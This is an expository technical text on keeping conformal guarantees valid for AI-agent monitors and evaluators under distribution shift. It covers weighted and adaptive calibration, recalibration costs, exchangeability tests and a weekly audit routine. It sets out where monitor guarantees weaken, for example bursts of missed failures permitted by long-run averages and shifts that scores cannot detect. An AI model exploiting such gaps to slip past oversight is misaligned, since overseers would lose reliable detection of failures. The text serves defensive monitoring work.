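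The method also assumes that the distribution of outcomes for a given request stays the same. A prompt change leaves the requests the same, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not move, however much the error rate has risen. A related method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to Podkopaev and Ramdas, weights cases by their outcome instead of their request. It applies when failures become more common but look the same as before.

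An auditor who can identify the groups whose proportions change may not need weights. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B's error rate averaged 9.9% but exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it exceeded the limit in no trials. The levels came from the same confidence scores as the threshold, which may exaggerate the effect. When another model's scores defined the levels, the error rate exceeded the limit in 31% of trials with a single threshold and 2% with separate ones. Separate thresholds work for any mix of the groups, as long as nothing changes within a group.

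### Weights for shifts that the agent causes

In a feedback loop, the next request depends on what happened before, so a single ratio of new to old requests is not enough. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the weights to this case. Suppose the auditor knows the values of all $n+1$ cases but not their order. The probability that the value $z_i$ belongs to the newest case is

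$$P(Z_{n+1}=z_i \mid \text{values}) = \frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(n+1)=i} f(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n+1)})}{\sum_{\sigma} f(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n+1)})},$$

where $f$ is the joint probability density and $\sigma$ runs over all orderings. These probabilities serve as the weights. If the data are exchangeable, all orderings are equally likely and every weight is $1/(n+1)$, as in ordinary conformal calibration.

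The formula holds for any joint distribution with a density, but the auditor would have to know $f$ and sum over every ordering of the cases, which means about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings for only 20 cases. Prinster and colleagues therefore derive practical versions for systems that choose their own next case. If the system's choice probabilities are known, and a case's outcome does not depend on when the system chooses it, most of $f$ cancels.

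An agent that picks the next support ticket from a queue might meet these conditions, but one that edits shared code generally does not, because its earlier edits change how hard a given ticket is to solve. The auditor could include the state of the code in each case's description, but almost every case would then be unique. Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on simulated protein design and on selecting training data, not on language-model agents.

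### Adjusting the threshold after each result

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, does not model the shift at all. As Barber and colleagues describe it, the method compares the coverage so far with the target and makes the next threshold stricter or looser. Suppose a monitor may miss 5% of failing episodes. Let $e_t$ be 1 if it misses failing episode $t$ and 0 if it catches it, and let $\alpha_t$ be the miss rate for which the company sets the current threshold. The rule is

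$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095 and each catch raises it by 0.0005. Adding up the changes over $T$ failing episodes gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

If the monitor stops every episode whenever $\alpha_t$ is zero or less, it cannot miss a failure then, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below −0.01. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.05, the miss rate over 1,000 failing episodes therefore exceeds the target by at most 0.06/(0.01 × 1,000) = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. This bound holds for any shift and any dependence between episodes.

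However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. If the monitor catches 950 failing episodes in a row and then misses 50 in a row, the average miss rate is exactly 5%. The long run of catches helps cause the misses that follow, because it raises $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to 0.525, which means the company is then aiming to miss more than half of all failures. A larger step size makes the threshold react faster but fluctuate more.

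The rule also needs the outcome of every failing episode before the next one. People review flagged episodes anyway, but they may discover a missed failure weeks later or never. If the company learns only of the failures it caught, the rule keeps loosening the threshold.

Some methods need less feedback. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) let a model answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise say that it does not know. The method learns only from users' thumbs up or down on the answers given. Each rating also applies to every lower threshold, because the model would have given the same answer there. The number of errors above the limit grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round shrinks to zero. But this too is a long-run guarantee, and it depends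 on users being able to tell when an answer is wrong.

### Recalibrating on fresh random samples

The most dependable remedy is to draw new episodes at random, have people label them, and repeat the original calibration. This works after any kind of shift, including a change of model, as long as nothing changes again between drawing the sample and using the new calibration.

Salem and colleagues measured how many labels this takes. They moved Llama 3.1 8B from one multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro, to another, ARC-Challenge, and calibrated a new threshold on labels from the second test, again with a limit of 10% wrong answers.

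| New labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |

Even 25 correct answers out of 25 cannot show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, because 0.9²⁵ is 7%. Keeping the old threshold, which let the model answer 29% of the questions, would have been needlessly strict. But recalibration does not guarantee a useful system. When Salem and colleagues moved thresholds between two sets of open-ended questions, the models answered nothing even with 500 new labels.

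Labeling errors also distort the threshold. When Salem and colleagues reversed a random 5% of the calibration labels, the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 85% to 57%. Reversing 10% lowered it to 9%. Most answers were right, so most reversals marked a right answer as wrong, which made the threshold stricter. A judge that systematically overlooks failures would instead make the threshold too loose.

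### Testing whether new scores still fit the old ones

Recalibration is expensive, so companies look for signs that they need it. A conformal test martingale converts the rank of each new score into a bet, like an e-process. For episode $t$, let $p_t$ be the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the episodes are exchangeable, $p_t$ is equally likely to take any of its possible values, whatever happened before. The auditor chooses a betting function $f$ that averages 1 over the range from 0 to 1 and calculates

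$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} f(p_s).$$

For example, an auditor worried about rising suspicion scores could set $f$ to 3 when the new score is in the highest tenth and to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, otherwise. The average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so if the data are exchangeable, the bet is fair and $M_t$ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If an update puts 40% of new episodes in the highest tenth and the betting starts at the update, $M_t$ reaches 20 after 10 to 14 episodes on average.

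The auditor does not know in advance when the update will come. One solution is to add a new unit of money before every episode:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,f(p_t), \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

Without a shift, the expected value of $R_t$ is $t$, the total amount paid in. An auditor who raises an alarm when $R_t$ reaches 10,000 will therefore go at least 10,000 episodes on average before a false alarm. In the example, the alarm comes on average at most about 36 episodes after the update. These delays assume a long record from before the update. New scores join the comparison as they arrive, so scores from after the shift eventually stop looking unusual, and an auditor who doesn't detect the shift early may miss it entirely.

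Some of these tests work on unlabeled scores. According to MAPIE, exchangeability tests often need labels, though these can arrive late or cover only a representative batch.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A test of exchangeability can also raise an alarm when the violation does little harm. Barber and colleagues describe a sequence in which the probability of a positive outcome alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half, such as 51% and 49%. Over a long period, no exchangeable sequence comes close to this one, so a good test would eventually reject exchangeability. Yet ordinary conformal prediction would lose at most 4 percentage points of coverage.

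Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose monitoring the failure rate directly. Let $U_0$ be an upper confidence bound on the rate before release, $L_t$ a lower bound on the average rate since release that stays valid under repeated checks, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ an increase the company can tolerate. The alarm sounds when

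$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

If the upper bound before release is 6% and the company tolerates another 2 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the evidence shows a rate above 8%. The auditor needs correct labels for a random sample of episodes, both before and after release.

The average failure rate since release reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of the first 10,000 reviewed episodes and 20% of the next 1,000. The average over all 11,000 is 6.4%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) compares a confidence interval built forwards from the start with one built backwards from the present, and raises an alarm if the two do not overlap. On average, this method detects larger increases in risk sooner.

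WATCH, a 2025 method by Drew Prinster and colleagues, combines shift detection with likelihood-ratio weights. The weights adapt to mild changes in the mix of inputs, so those changes do not cause alarms. An alarm points to either a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes or inputs unlike any in the old data, and the method helps the auditor tell which has happened.

A test that finds no shift does not prove exchangeability, because every test has limited power and is sensitive only to particular patterns. If an agent's failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, an exact test at the 5% level with 100 reviewed episodes misses the change 45% of the time. A test based on suspicion scores cannot detect a change in outcomes that does not affect the scores, such as when a booking tool starts failing silently. A test that uses only episodes since release cannot detect a shift that happened on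 the day of release, because it has no earlier episodes for comparison.

### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, address the weakness of long-run averages. Their example is a hospital whose contract limits errors to 5% of the answers its AI system releases. An early cluster of errors breaks the contract, even if the average later recovers. The hospital also retrains the model every week, so a fixed calibration set would soon be out of date.

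The method, published in May 2026, considers 15 possible confidence thresholds and runs an e-process for each against the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe. An automatic checker marks every answer right or wrong. For a threshold $q$, let $A_s(q)$ be 1 if the system would release answer $s$ at that threshold, and let $V_s$ be 1 if the answer is right. The evidence that $q$ is safe is

$$E_t(q) = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\Big(1-\lambda_s\,A_s(q)\big[(1-V_s)-\alpha\big]\Big).$$

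With an error limit $\alpha$ of 20%, the largest bet $\lambda_s$ in the adaptive betting rule is 0.625. At that bet, each right answer multiplies the evidence by 1.125, and each wrong one halves it. The system uses the most permissive threshold with enough evidence, and releases nothing if no threshold has enough. Limiting the overall risk of a false certificate to 5% requires evidence of about 493 for each threshold, which takes at least 53 right answers in a row.

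The proof allows the model to change between rounds. It assumes that a stricter threshold never has a higher error rate, and that the error rates of certified thresholds drift only within a set limit. It lets the observed error rate exceed $\alpha$ by a margin that shrinks as the number of released answers grows. The method is useful only if the checker's result arrives after the decision to release, because otherwise the hospital could withhold every answer that fails the check.

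Khosravi and Huo counted a violation whenever the error rate among released answers exceeded the limit.

| Test | Streams over the limit | Answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks | 0 of 480 | 29% to 72% at the main settings |
| Five tests with models retrained during use | 0 of 100 | At least 50% |
| Sixteen deliberately unfavourable orderings | 0 of 160 | None in 9 of the 16 |

In the sixteen unfavourable orderings, adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit in 15, with error rates of up to 23%. Its guarantee covers only the long-run average, so this does not contradict it. Conformal Selective Acting never exceeded the limit, but in nine of the orderings it released no answers. This does not fit Khosravi and Huo's description of their method as the only one tested that both respects the limit and keeps releasing answers in every setting.

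The 480 streams also don't count as 480 independent successes, because they reuse eight benchmarks with different orders and limits. An auditor therefore cannot apply the 3/n rule to them. All the tests used a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Khosravi and Huo leave the study of judges that make mistakes to future work.

### Forecasts for changing agents

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, ICML 2026) forecasts the quality scores of 50 agents from 18 signals collected hourly. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the prediction intervals' actual coverage was within 2 percentage points of the stated level. Adaptive conformal inference widened the intervals by 35% after a new version of an agent came out, then narrowed them again.

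Coverage for individual agents averaged 80.4%, and it was between 72% and 90% for 90% of the 50 agents. An adaptive interval widens only after it misses, so it gives the least protection right after a release. An agent can also be unsafe even when the interval contains the next day's quality score, because coverage measures only how predictable the score is.

A predictor that was accurate for earlier agents can also be inaccurate for a new one. Cao's *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (September 2026) studied a predictor that reads the beginning of a coding agent's run and stops the run when success or failure seems at least 95% certain. Using 4,989 runs by ten agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Cao trained the predictor on nine agents' runs and applied it to the tenth's, repeating this so that each agent was held out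 once.

| Prediction | Early decisions | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,465 | 96.6% | 94.6% |
| Failure | 357 | 96.1% | 85.4% |

If a company had used the failure predictions to stop runs and save money, about one in seven of the runs it stopped would therefore have succeeded. Much of the excess confidence came from differences in the agents' overall success rates. Correcting for these differences reduced the excess from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points, but Cao calculated the correction from the new agent's actual results, which a company would not yet have.

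Cao found no sign that the predictor transferred badly to new agents in general. When one predictor was used on two new agents, the typical difference between their corrected errors was 1.8 points for success predictions and 3.9 for failure predictions. But two large errors persisted whichever other agents were in the training data. The predictor overstated GPT-5 mini's success by 13.8 points and Claude Opus 4.6's failure by 11.1 points. Neither error was confirmed on a second benchmark, where the predictor made no early success predictions for GPT-5 mini. An average over earlier agents is poor evidence about the next one, so the company has to check each new agent separately.

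### A working routine

Suppose a company's agent completes 10,000 episodes a week, and a monitor decides which of them to stop. A routine for keeping its guarantees up to date could have four parts:

1. **Random review quota.** People review 100 randomly chosen episodes each week, including stopped ones. They also investigate complaints and suspicious episodes, but keep these out of the estimates unless they had a known chance of selection.
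2. **Version log.** The company records which versions of the model, prompt, tools, monitor and judge each episode used. Every threshold has a certificate that lists these versions, the dates of the calibration data and the target population.
3. **Triggers for recalibration.** Before changing the model, prompt or monitor, the company runs the new version on recent requests and sets a new threshold. If the ranks of the scores shift, it looks for the cause in the log. If the failure rate rises beyond the tolerated level, it sends more episodes to people until a new threshold is ready.
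4. **Expiry.** A certificate ends on a fixed date, or earlier if any listed version changes.

The review quota limits how quickly the company can recalibrate. If 5% of episodes fail, 100 weekly reviews contain about 95 harmless episodes but only about five failures. That is enough to set a new 95% threshold on false alarms every week, but collecting the 19 failures needed for a 95% threshold on missed failures takes about four weeks. Meanwhile, the company can use a stricter threshold or require human approval for risky actions.

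The total variation bound gives the certificate a rough expiry date. If the distribution moves by at most 0.001 a day and the company can accept a drop in coverage from 95% to 92%, the certificate lasts 30 days. Nobody knows the daily drift in advance, but the company can apply its old thresholds to later random reviews and see how quickly their coverage fell.

Frequent renewal also raises the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. If each monthly certificate independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in a year is 46%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the company can limit each certificate's chance of being wrong to one twelfth of that. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, this raises the minimum number of independent harmless episodes per calibration from 59 to 107, slightly more than one week of reviews provides.
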